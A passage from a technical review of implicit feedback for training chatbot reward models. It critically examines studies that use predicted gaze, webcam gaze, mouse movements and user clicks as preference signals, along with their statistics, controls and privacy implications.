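| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 50.9 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 | 41.2 | 60.5 |

The numbers are preference accuracy in percent. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report gains of more than 10% in relative terms. The largest gain on HelpSteer2, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is nine percentage points, or 17% in relative terms.

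### How far to trust the gains

The results for OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The reported margins, often half a point or less, measure only the variation between runs. They don't include the sampling error that comes from using small test sets. At these accuracies, the standard error from sampling alone is 2.2 points for OASST1 (416 pairs) and 2.6 points for HelpSteer2 (364 pairs).

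Both models are tested on the same pairs, so some of the chance variation cancels in the comparison. If exactly one model is right on a quarter of the OASST1 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. The gains in the table, 4.3 to 6.0 points (18 to 25 more correct predictions), are then roughly two standard errors. The table also shows the best of several gaze variants for each model, which slightly overstates the benefit of gaze.

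The gains are very consistent. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested 15 combinations of starting model, predictor and method on each of two datasets, and all 30 averages beat the text-only model. These results are far from independent, because they share two test sets and six text-only baselines, but it would still be surprising if the whole pattern came from chance. Something in the gaze models probably helps, at least in this setup.

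The text-only baselines are weak, which leaves plenty of room for any change to help. A text-only model that gets 53% to 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs right has learned almost nothing about them, and on RewardBench two of the three text-only models score below chance. A model well below chance has learned patterns from OASST1 that favour the wrong response in many of the new pairs, so a change that merely weakened those patterns would raise its score. With gaze the models reached about 60%, while the reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 80% even with partly randomised labels.

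Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baselines to small models and small training sets, and they present the RewardBench results only as a side contribution. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether predicted gaze would improve a reward model that already works well.

### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward assigns reading time only to the word a reader would be looking at. But people reading English also pick up useful information from three or four letters to the left of the point they are looking at, and 14 or 15 to the right. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours before passing it to GazeReward.

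They use a bell curve with a different width on each side. Token j passes some of its time to token i in proportion to the weight

k(j→i) = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

where σ is σ_left for tokens before j, and σ_right for j itself and the tokens after it. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights from token j ensures that no reading time appears or disappears. The new value for token i is the sum of what it receives from every token, including itself:

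g_i = Σ_j T_j × k(j→i) / Σ_m k(j→m)

Here T_j is the original predicted time for token j. Training adjusts both widths along with the rest of the reward model.

With σ_left set to 1 and σ_right set to 2, three tokens with predicted times of 1, 6 and 2 have the following shares.

| From | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (time 1) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Token 2 (time 6) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
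| Token 3 (time 2) | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Multiplying each row by its token's time and adding up the columns gives new values of 2.0, 3.5 and 3.5. The total is still 9, but the second token no longer has a sharp peak because much of its time has moved to the third.

Lee and colleagues trained each version with six random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds.

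| Dataset and model | GazeReward | With spreading |
|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.4 ± 3.9 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 74.8 ± 1.3 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.2 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 1.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 59.5 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 65.7 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 0.5 |

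Both large gains on OASST1 are with GazeConcat, which was unstable without spreading. The gain is under two points with GazeAdd, which was more stable. Spreading may therefore help mostly by preventing bad training runs. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that a high value on a single token can disrupt the model and that smoothing reduces the effect of such noise.

Lee and colleagues' baseline also casts doubt on the precision of the original results. For Llama 3 8B with the same gaze measure and method, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported 69.3% with a margin of 0.6 over three seeds. Lee and colleagues found almost the same average over six seeds, but with a standard deviation of 4.9. They left out very long inputs and handled batches a little differently, which might explain part of the difference in spread, but it is more likely that three seeds were too few to show how much the results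 vary.

The gain is by far the clearest on UltraFeedback, but its labels come from an AI model. The gain there is therefore better agreement with an AI labeller, which might not carry over to people.

The study's main limitation is that it has no text-only baseline. It compares two ways of using predicted gaze with each other, so it cannot show whether spreading improves a useful signal or repairs damage done by the unspread signal. On HelpSteer2, Lee and colleagues reached 62.6% with spreading, about the same as the 62.4% that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had already reached without it, using GazeAdd.

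Lee and colleagues also varied the shape of the spread, using Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat on OASST1. Spreading the time evenly over a window from one token to the left to four to the right gave 70.2%, and a bell curve fixed at the same 1:4 ratio gave 71.5%. A symmetric curve whose width was learned in training gave 74.2%, and the version with two learned widths gave 74.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how much to smooth. The fixed curve, which had human-like proportions, captured less than half of the gain, which suggests that resemblance to human vision was not the main cause.

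The learned widths partly support the comparison with human reading. On OASST1 and UltraFeedback, the average width was larger on the right than on the left, as it is in people. However, the values differed a lot between seeds, and on HelpSteer2 the order was reversed, with 3.2 tokens on the left and 1.9 on the right. Lee and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2 is less informative because it has only two responses to most prompts, whereas the other datasets allowed them to pair the best response with the worst. The learned curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with OB1-reader, an established simulation of human reading, but a symmetric curve of similar overall width reached 0.90.

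### Splitting a reward across an answer

A more accurate reward model is only useful if it leads to a better policy or makes one cheaper to train. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) tested this with two methods in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. GazeRM uses a GazeReward model to score the policy's answers. GazeDistrib leaves the reward model unchanged and uses predicted gaze to decide which tokens in an answer should get the credit.

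Credit is a problem because a reward model gives one score to a whole answer. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm for RLHF, that score usually arrives at the last token. The algorithm then has to work out which of several hundred earlier choices deserved it. GazeDistrib gives each token its own share of the reward R, depending on its predicted total reading time t:

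r_i = R × exp(t_i) / Σ_j exp(t_j)

For three tokens with reading times of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2, the exponentials are 1.11, 1.65 and 3.32, which add to 6.07. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55. If the whole answer had a reward of 2, its tokens would receive 0.36, 0.54 and 1.09. The shares add to one, so the answer's total reward stays the same.

Galliamov and colleagues ran PPO three times with each method. They scored each policy on its improvement over its starting version, using a separate reward model that was not used in training.

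| Method | LLaMA, steps to converge | LLaMA, final score | Mistral, steps to converge | Mistral, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 41 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeRM | 28 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 31 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Both methods converged in far fewer steps, with about the same final scores. This saves computing time but not labels. The separate reward model is also only a rough measure of quality, as it matches human choices on just 69% of pairs in the dataset used for the LLaMA policy. No people compared the finished policies.

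The speed-up is large enough to be real, but it may have little to do with gaze. Feedback throughout an answer could help the policy however the reward is divided. Galliamov and colleagues took the idea from Chan and colleagues (2024), who split rewards using the reward model's attention weights and also found faster convergence, without any connection to human readers. Galliamov and colleagues do not report how their method compares with the attention-based one, or with the obvious baseline of giving every token an equal share.

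In practice, the formula may even split the reward almost equally, depending on the units of t. With times of 100, 500 and 1,200 milliseconds instead of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 seconds, the last token would get nearly all the reward. With very small numbers, every token would get nearly the same amount. Galliamov and colleagues also list average predicted gaze values for different kinds of word, which range from 0.01 for "to" up to 0.27 for verbs. On that scale, a verb would get only 29% more reward than "to".

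Galliamov and colleagues provide a partial check by repeating the experiment with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several answers to the same prompt and compares them. GRPO normally applies an answer's score equally to all its tokens, so it already has something like an equal split. The speed-up was only about 1.3 times, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 times in PPO, as one would expect if part of the benefit in PPO came simply from spreading the reward out. This evidence is weak because the GRPO curves track rewards during training, which Galliamov and colleagues themselves consider less reliable than scores from the separate reward model.

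GazeRM doesn't split the reward, so its results need another explanation. It might give more accurate scores, or it might only give scores that are further apart, which would push the policy harder against the penalty for moving away from its starting version.

### Gaze in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no reward model to add gaze to, so researchers have used gaze to build the training pairs or change the loss.

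Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) took the first route in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*. They used eye-tracking feedback to create DPO preference pairs for controlled sentiment generation, in which a language model learns to write text with a chosen emotional tone, and concluded that this feedback can be a valuable signal. According to *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, a review by Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), the eye movements came from Eyettention, a model that predicts the order in which a reader's eyes visit the words of a sentence. The method builds on sentiment classifiers that receive words in this order.

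This use of predicted gaze comes closest to replacing preference labels, because gaze helps decide which text is preferred. But judging whether a film review is positive is much easier than judging a chatbot's answers, because it depends mostly on the wording and two readers will usually agree. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues criticise the approach as specific to one task and dataset, so they add gaze to the reward model instead.

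Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, changed the loss, and they used recorded gaze. Their data come from 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person saw only one version of a pair. The aim was to teach a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to tell whether a sentence is grammatical. To the ordinary DPO loss they added a constant times

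similarity(h₁, h₀) × distance(g₁, g₀)

The extra loss is the product of two factors. The first is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two sentences, which ranges from −1 to 1. The second is the distance between the two sets of eye measures, such as the number of fixations and their total duration. If the similarity is 0.9, a gaze distance of 2 gives an extra loss of 1.8, and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.45. Training therefore makes the two representations less similar, and the effect is stronger when people read the sentences very differently.

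The distance shows how differently people read the two sentences but not which one is grammatical, so the method depends entirely on existing labels. Any benefit would have to come from information about how serious an error is, which a simple label leaves out.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar sentence types | Accuracy, unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| DPO, text only | 72.6 | 67.2 |
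| DPO with similarity term, no gaze | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| DPO with recorded gaze, all measures | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| DPO with recorded gaze, counts only, averaged over readers | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| The same, plus predicted gaze for 30 more pairs | 76.2 | 73.5 |

When Bondar and colleagues added the similarity term without gaze, they still got about half of the improvement over text-only DPO. Without that comparison, they would have credited all of it to eye movements. The other half seems to depend on gaze, but multiplying by gaze distance also changes the overall strength of the extra loss, and a stronger loss might have worked just as well without gaze. Giving each sentence pair the gaze distance of a different pair would keep the strength the same and show which explanation is right.

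Predicted gaze did not help, but this was a weak test. Eyettention cannot predict how long fixations last, and the researchers added its predictions to a version that even recorded gaze had not improved.

### Whether predicted gaze contains any new information

A frozen predictor always gives the same output for the same text. If f is the predictor, then for any two responses A and B,

P(A preferred | A, B, f(A), f(B)) = P(A preferred | A, B)

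Once the text is known, predicted gaze gives no further information about what somebody will prefer. It would be the same whether the annotator loved the answer or hated it. Recorded gaze can differ between two people reading the same answer, and the difference may reflect their opinions. Predicted gaze is not implicit feedback under the definition used for recorded eye movements and clicks, because it does not record anything a person did. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues and Galliamov and colleagues nevertheless present it as a human signal.

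Predicted gaze can still be useful despite the equation. A table of people's heights and weights already contains their body mass index, but a simple model may predict heart disease better if the index is added as a column. A reward model with only 6,000 training pairs might likewise benefit from a useful property of the text calculated in advance. The argument does rule out any gain from knowing how this reader reacted to this response, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. There are three main candidates.

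One is the predictor's built-in knowledge of reading. It was trained on real readers' gaze, which may have taught it things that the preference labels don't reveal. Many of these are simple. *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals* (2019) lists word length, frequency and predictability as influences on how long and how often people look at a word. Some gaze predictors use little more than these properties, according to *A Survey on Using Gaze Behaviour for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

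Gaze predictors capture some of what makes text difficult to read. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used one to steer a language model towards easier or harder text. People read the easier texts faster and rated them as easier. If people prefer answers that are easy to read, such a predictor could help a reward model. But a language model with 8 billion parameters should already capture fairly well which words are long, rare or unexpected. In OASST-ETC, predicted gaze also separated preferred from rejected answers less well than recorded gaze on most measures.

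Extra capacity could also explain the gains. GazeReward has an additional network, and GazeConcat also makes the input longer. Llama and Mistral process their input from left to right, so in GazeConcat they receive predicted reading times for the entire response before the first word of the text. This gives the model an early indication of the response's length and extra steps to process it.

Finally, gaze features might act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. This is more valuable when the training set is small. Regularisation would also explain why GazeReward improved with both predictors and with every set of measures. The gains barely depended on which gaze features were used, as one would expect if the features' content did not matter much.

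Research on other language tasks supports the idea that the individual reader is unimportant. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance*, trained a model to imitate the average eye movements of 365 people reading news sentences. Its artificial eye movements improved performance on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and recognising paraphrases about as much as real ones did. The right answer in these tasks depends on the text, so ignoring who is reading loses nothing. Preferences depend partly on the reader, so the difference between real and artificial gaze should matter more for them.

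### The missing controls

A few cheap experiments would help to separate these explanations. Each replaces predicted gaze with something that shares some of its properties.

| Replacement | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|
| Random numbers for each token | The benefit comes from extra capacity or regularisation |
| Predicted reading times shuffled among the words of a response | The total or spread of reading times matters, but not which words get them |
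| Word length and word frequency | Simple properties of words are enough, and gaze data are unnecessary |
| An equal share of the reward for every token | Any way of spreading the reward speeds up training |

Neither Lopez-Cardona and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report any of the first three. Lee and colleagues' "uniform" condition only smooths the predicted reading times and still feeds them to the model, so it is not a control. Galliamov and colleagues did not run the fourth. Bondar and colleagues' comparison without gaze is the only one of this kind, and it accounted for about half of the apparent benefit.

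Until someone runs these controls, the safest conclusion is that extra features computed from the text can help small reward models trained on little data. There is no good evidence yet that the features have to come from a model of human gaze. The word-frequency control would be especially useful because anyone can count letters and look up word frequencies without a gaze predictor. If those features worked equally well, there would be little reason to use a gaze predictor.

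### What this means for human labels

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained on 6,567 labelled pairs from OASST1 and 5,938 from HelpSteer2, with and without gaze. Adding gaze therefore improved their results but did not reduce the number of human labels they needed. GazeDistrib also starts from a reward model trained on preference labels, and it would spread that model's reward over an answer even if the reward were biased.

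Predicted gaze could still save labels if a model with gaze and half the labels did as well as a text-only model with all of them. On OASST1 that would save about 3,300 labels, or $3,300 at a dollar each, and the predictor costs next to nothing to run. None of these studies tested this by varying the number of labels. The saving would probably shrink as datasets grow, because a reward model with more examples can learn whatever the predictor calculates from the text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list larger models and datasets as future work.

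## Mouse movement and webcam gaze from people reading chatbot answers

A recording of a reader's own behaviour, unlike predicted gaze, might show how that reader reacted to an answer, and most laptops already have the webcam and pointer needed for such a recording. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested mouse movement and webcam gaze in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Their dataset, IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), contains recordings of both from crowd workers who asked chatbots questions and judged the answers.

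### Recording crowd workers at home

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles that the researchers had chosen to be familiar by name but not well known, then had to ask at least three questions about it and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker marked the better answer before asking the next question. In another 641, one chatbot answered, and the worker rated each answer and compared it with the previous one. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet.

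About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position, the estimated position of the worker's gaze, and the text character under each. The gaze estimates came from WebGazer, free software that runs in a web browser. Workers calibrated it by clicking eight buttons around the screen several times each, and the software treated the position of each click as the position of their gaze.

Chang and colleagues flagged 39 of the 83 workers because their recorded gaze was too rarely on the answers or did not get far enough through them. They then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people. These filters exclude people whose webcams worked badly as well as careless workers, so the results probably overstate how well webcam gaze works.

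The published counts are confusing. The paper gives 1,336 as both the number of tasks completed by all 83 workers and the size of the dataset from the remaining 59, although the removed workers had done 9.4% of the tasks. It also describes the 695 side-by-side items as whole tasks in one place and as single questions in another.

### What a webcam can measure

WebGazer's estimates are usually several centimetres off. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested it on 101 people using their own computers. The average error was 4.5 cm just after calibration and 6.2 cm a few minutes later, after a game that encouraged people to move their heads. Belopolsky and Perdreau co-founded a company that makes a rival tracker, which was off by 2.2 cm in a sample of the same size, so they have an interest in WebGazer doing badly. But their result is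 close to what WebGazer's developers reported. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), a dataset of webcam recordings of people reading, cites the developers' figure of 4.17 degrees, or about 4.4 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm. The laboratory tracker in Papadopoulos and colleagues' image study was off by about 8 mm.

An error of 4.5 cm spans several lines of text, even in the large type that the IFLLM website used. The error matters less for working out which of two side-by-side answers someone is looking at, since each box might be 15 cm wide on a laptop. Webcam gaze can therefore show roughly how long a person spent on each answer, but not which words they dwelt on.

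Workers had to reach 70% on an accuracy check before they could start, but Chang and colleagues do not explain what the percentage measures. In *WebQAmGaze*, a similar score is the share of gaze samples that land within 100 pixels of a target. During the IFLLM check, workers looked only at the centre of the screen. Belopolsky and Perdreau found that WebGazer's estimates shift towards the centre when people look near the edges, so a good score at the centre is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. Workers who chose several topics calibrated only once, which left more time for errors to grow.

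### Why the mouse follows reading in long answers

People don't usually keep the mouse where they are looking. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results* (2025) found that gaze and cursor were on average 373 pixels apart on search result pages (around 10 cm on a typical desktop monitor), almost twice an earlier estimate. *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* (2023) notes that some people point at the text as they read, while others leave the mouse still or use it only to scroll. Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, argued that the meaning of cursor movements depends on whether the person is reading, hesitating, scrolling or about to click.

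Long answers on the IFLLM website overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse into a box to scroll through it. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated in medium and long answers, but only weakly in short ones, which needed no scrolling. Consistent with this, the reward model relied much more on gaze when Chang and colleagues trained it on short answers alone.

The workers' instructions, as well as scrolling, may help explain the correlation. According to an appendix, the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Some presumably did, which makes the mouse a less natural signal than the paper's title suggests. Ordinary chatbot users get no such instruction, so their mouse movements will probably follow their reading less closely.

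de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, went further and made it impossible to read without the mouse. They considered webcams too inaccurate for the small eye movements of reading. Instead, they blurred a prompt and two responses, and annotators had to move the mouse over the text to reveal it. Their dataset, PreferRead, has 1,000 pairs, each judged by three of 300 annotators. People went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%.

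Re-reading is a weak guide to preference. If we guess that a person prefers whichever response they re-read, and toss a coin if they re-read both or neither, we are right 56.5% of the time, which is 50% plus half the difference between the re-reading rates for preferred and rejected responses. Re-reading may be a better guide to label quality, since annotators who re-read responses agreed with each other more, while long reading times went with lower agreement. However, blurring the text adds to annotators' work, so PreferRead is closer to a cheap replacement for an eye tracker than to feedback that users produce anyway.

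### Predicting the preferred answer

Chang and colleagues turned each recording into well over 100 numerical features. The only text features are the lengths of the question and the two answers. The behavioural features include how long the mouse and gaze spent on each answer, the furthest character they reached, and their average position in each of 20 equal slices of time. Some versions leave out periods when the worker seemed to be typing or marking a preference.

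The reward model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mouse spent longer on the left answer than on the right, to estimate which answer the worker preferred. Averaging the trees' estimates gives a prediction and a measure of confidence.

| Model | Preference accuracy on 695 pairs |
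|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text only, no training | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, text only, no training | 55.0% |
| ModernBERT base, trained on text | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT base, text and selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, selected features without mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest, selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
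| Random forest, selected features | 64.2% |

The text-only models were barely more accurate than guessing. The workers chose between fluent answers from good chatbots on topics they knew little about, so their choices may have been partly arbitrary. Each worker also had a different conversation, so no two workers judged the same pair of answers, and there is no agreement rate from which to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

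The headline figure of 64.2% is probably too high because of how Chang and colleagues selected the features. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The result is fair only if the labels in the test part have had no influence on the model. But they first trained a forest on all the pairs, including those later used for testing, and kept the 50 features with the largest weights. With so many features and only 695 pairs, some features will match the workers' choices by luck, and the selection favoured those. Selecting features separately within each training set would have kept the test labels from influencing the model.

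The safer figure is therefore 60.7%, which was obtained without feature selection. Dropping useless features can also bring a real improvement, so the true accuracy may be a little higher. The versions without mouse or without gaze data also used selected features, and the 1.8-point gap between them is too small to show that the mouse is the better signal.

How the data were split may also matter. If the 695 pairs include several questions from one conversation, a model could train on some of them and be tested on the others. Adding the identities of the five most active workers as features did not help, which suggests that the forest wasn't just learning which side each person tended to pick. But it could still have learned how those people use a mouse. In another study of behavioural signals, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem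 by keeping each user's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Chang and colleagues do not mention doing this.

They also leave out a simple baseline, a random forest trained only on the three lengths. The text-only models in the table are language models, which can be hard to train on a few hundred examples. The forest they did train gave little weight to the lengths, but the furthest character someone reached is closely tied to the length of the answer. Some of the five-point gain over text could therefore come from length or from using a different kind of model. The gain is also only about two standard errors if the forest and the text model disagree on half the pairs.

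If the 60.7% figure is accurate and the errors are random, about 22 of these labels match one explicit choice by the worker. At 64.2%, the number falls to 12 or 13. The labels could still be worthwhile for a company that records mouse movements from millions of conversations at almost no cost. If a company has to hire annotators to produce the recordings, it makes more sense to ask them which answer they prefer.

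### Effect on trained policies

Chang and colleagues next trained eight small language models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the predicted preferences. Each model first learned to imitate the chatbots' answers, then went through one round of DPO on the same side-by-side pairs, labelled by either one of the reward models or the workers. For each of 300 test questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from before and after DPO on a scale from 1 to 10.

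| Source of labels | Preference accuracy | Average gain in score | Wins and losses against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' explicit labels | n/a | 0.11 | 49.5% and 46.3% |
| ModernBERT, text | 55.5% | 0.12 | 49.4% and 45.5% |
| ModernBERT, text and selected features | 59.0% | 0.20 | 50.7% and 45.0% |
| Random forest, gaze and text | 60.9% | 0.11 | 48.7% and 46.7% |
| Random forest, mouse and text | 62.7% | 0.35 | 53.5% and 42.0% |
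| Random forest, mouse, gaze and text | 64.2% | 0.19 | 50.1% and 45.9% |

The mouse-and-text labels gave the largest gain, and all eight models improved. The judge did not help produce the training labels, so the gain did not come from training on the judge's own biases. A preference for long answers does not explain the gain either, because the average answer became shorter, from 229 to 203 in the paper's unit of length. The gain over the starting model was 0.22 points for short answers and 0.43 for long ones, which fits the idea that mouse movement is most informative when people have to scroll.

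Adding gaze raised preference accuracy by 1.5 points but cut the policy's gain almost in half, from 0.35 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that the forest overfitted to noise in the webcam data, which is plausible given how inaccurate WebGazer is and how they selected the features. However, the drop is only about two standard errors, and those errors do not seem to include variation from retraining the models. Scores for individual models are even noisier. The judge gave the same OLMo starting model an average of 4.23 in one set of comparisons and 4.62 in another.

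The result for explicit labels is the strangest, because the reward models were trained to predict those labels. However, the conditions differed in training method as well as in labels. Policies trained on predicted preferences used rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, which let the training emphasise pairs on which the reward model was confident. Chang and colleagues used ordinary DPO for the explicit labels because workers' choices came with no confidence scores, and they conclude that confidence is important.

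Confidence scores cannot fully explain the result, because the text-only and gaze-and-text models also supplied them for rDPO, and their policies did no better than those trained on explicit labels. The forest may also have cleaned up the labels by averaging over many choices, which would cancel some of the workers' random errors. The researchers could have tested this by training on the forest's predictions with ordinary DPO, or by adding a measure of confidence to the explicit labels, such as workers' ratings of how sure they were. Without such a test, the experiment does not show that tracking people's mouse movements is better than asking for their preferences.

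### The human check

Chang and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge answers from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 30 of the test questions. Two workers judged each pair after searching the web to check a claim from each answer. The comparison covered the forest with all selected features and the text-only model, but not the mouse-and-text forest that had done best with the AI judge, so people did not check the study's largest gain.

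After DPO with the forest's labels, workers rated the model's answer higher overall than the starting model's in 36.7% of cases and lower in 15.0%. The average gain of 0.38 was statistically significant. When workers compared the two answers directly, they favoured the new one by 50.0% to 36.7%, but this difference was not significant. They found the new answers more relevant and perhaps more factual, but slightly less informative. After DPO with text-only labels, workers preferred the starting model's answers in direct comparisons, by 47.5% to 28.8%.

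This experiment's summary table lists the change in overall rating for the text-only policy as −0.407, but the detailed table lists it as −0.051. In the detailed table, −0.407 is the result of the direct comparison, so the summary probably uses the wrong number and makes the forest's advantage in overall ratings look almost twice as large as it was.

People and the AI judge also disagreed about this model. Over all 300 questions, the judge gave Llama 3.2 3B a larger gain from text-only labels (0.54) than from the forest's labels (0.38), the reverse of what people found on the 30. The correlation between the judge's overall ratings and a worker's was 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 between two workers. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very strong, and 30 questions are far too few to resolve the disagreement.

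### From crowd workers to ordinary users

The forest learned from the workers' explicit labels, so IFLLM does not show that behaviour can replace labels altogether, but it might reduce the number needed. A developer could train a forest on a few hundred labelled conversations and apply it to many unlabelled ones. This would work only if the forest also predicted accurately for new people, which is uncertain because 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

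The workers were also reading in order to judge, because they had to mark a preference before they could ask another question. Some features include the time they spent marking it. The mouse may linger on an answer because the worker has already picked it, as with the late shift in gaze. This might not happen when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Most chatbots show only one answer at a time, and the results for that setting are much weaker. When Chang and colleagues used the recordings to predict a worker's rating of a single answer, their predictions explained only about 5% of the variance. They did better at predicting whether the worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, reaching 62.9% accuracy on 248 pairs balanced so that each outcome was about equally common. But in the original data, always guessing that the worker preferred the current answer would have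 been right more often, 70% of the time.

Behaviour is also more ambiguous outside a controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, using 6,589 queries from a commercial search engine. If a user reads one of the linked pages for more than 30 seconds, the overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have made the user curious. Behaviour still helped predict users' satisfaction ratings. The best text-only method had a correlation of 0.37 with the ratings. Standard models that also used time on screen, clicks and follow-up searches reached 0.41, and a language model trained to interpret each action in context reached 0.46. The comparison somewhat favours behaviour, because the models that used it had trained on thousands of ratings and the text-only language models had not.

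A more basic limit is that the signal exists only for answers that somebody has read, so the IFLLM forest needs a new recording for each pair. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that every new round of RLHF would require showing users the new answers. A developer could avoid this by using the forest to label a batch of recorded conversations and training a text-only reward model on those labels, although that model would also learn the forest's mistakes.

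### Consent and privacy law

An ethics board approved the IFLLM study. Workers consented to the data collection on a page that mentioned the webcam, and their browsers separately asked for permission to use it. The researchers stored gaze positions but no video, and anonymised worker IDs before releasing the data. They warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse movements are easier to track unnoticed, because a website can record them without the browser asking the user for permission.

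In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include mouse or gaze recordings tied to a user's account. A company needs a legal basis for using them, such as consent, and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. Belopolsky and Perdreau handled their webcam data under such an assessment. The regulation's stricter rules for biometric data apply only when the purpose is to identify someone, which is not normally necessary to work out which answer a person liked. In the United States, much of the relevant law is at state level. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, for example, covers scans of the iris, retina and face geometry. It does not list gaze or mouse movements, but it could still cover a webcam tracker that maps a user's face to find the eyes.

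## Clicks, edits, replies and ratings left by users

Ordinary chatbot logs contain evidence of users' opinions, which can be collected without a webcam or mouse tracker. Users copy text, rewrite drafts, complain in the next message and occasionally press a thumbs-up button. Search engines and recommender systems have trained on similar behaviour for more than twenty years. Chatbot logs are harder to use because after most answers, users do nothing that shows what they thought.

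### From search results to chatbots

In 2002 Thorsten Joachims showed how to turn search clicks into comparisons between results. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and seventh results on a page. People click high-ranked results partly because they see them first, so a click alone is weak evidence of quality. But this person probably looked at the second result before clicking the third, and passed over it. Joachims therefore counted the third result as preferred to the second, and the seventh as preferred to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. These comparisons have the same form as preference labels, but collecting them doesn't require asking anyone to compare results.

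Chatbots usually show one answer, so users have no alternatives to skip. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* points out that users also rarely click the links in chatbot answers, and that the meaning of those clicks is unclear.

Ratings are scarce too. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to rate answers, and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of chatbot messages at Meta receive a heart. The paper calls hearts implicit feedback, but they are explicit feedback as defined here because users give them on purpose. Hearts share a problem with copies and clicks, because all three come only from users who choose to act.

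### Why silence is not disapproval

Suppose a company records which answers users copy, across 1,000 answers to factual questions and 1,000 from casual conversations. Users like more of the conversational answers but seldom copy them, because few people need that text elsewhere.

| | Factual answers | Conversational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked (the company cannot see this) | 600 | 800 |
| Chance that a user copies an answer they like | 50% | 5% |
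| Copies recorded | 300 | 40 |
| Approval if silence counts as dislike | 30% | 4% |
| Likes that each copy stands for | 2 | 20 |
| Approval after weighting | 60% | 80% |

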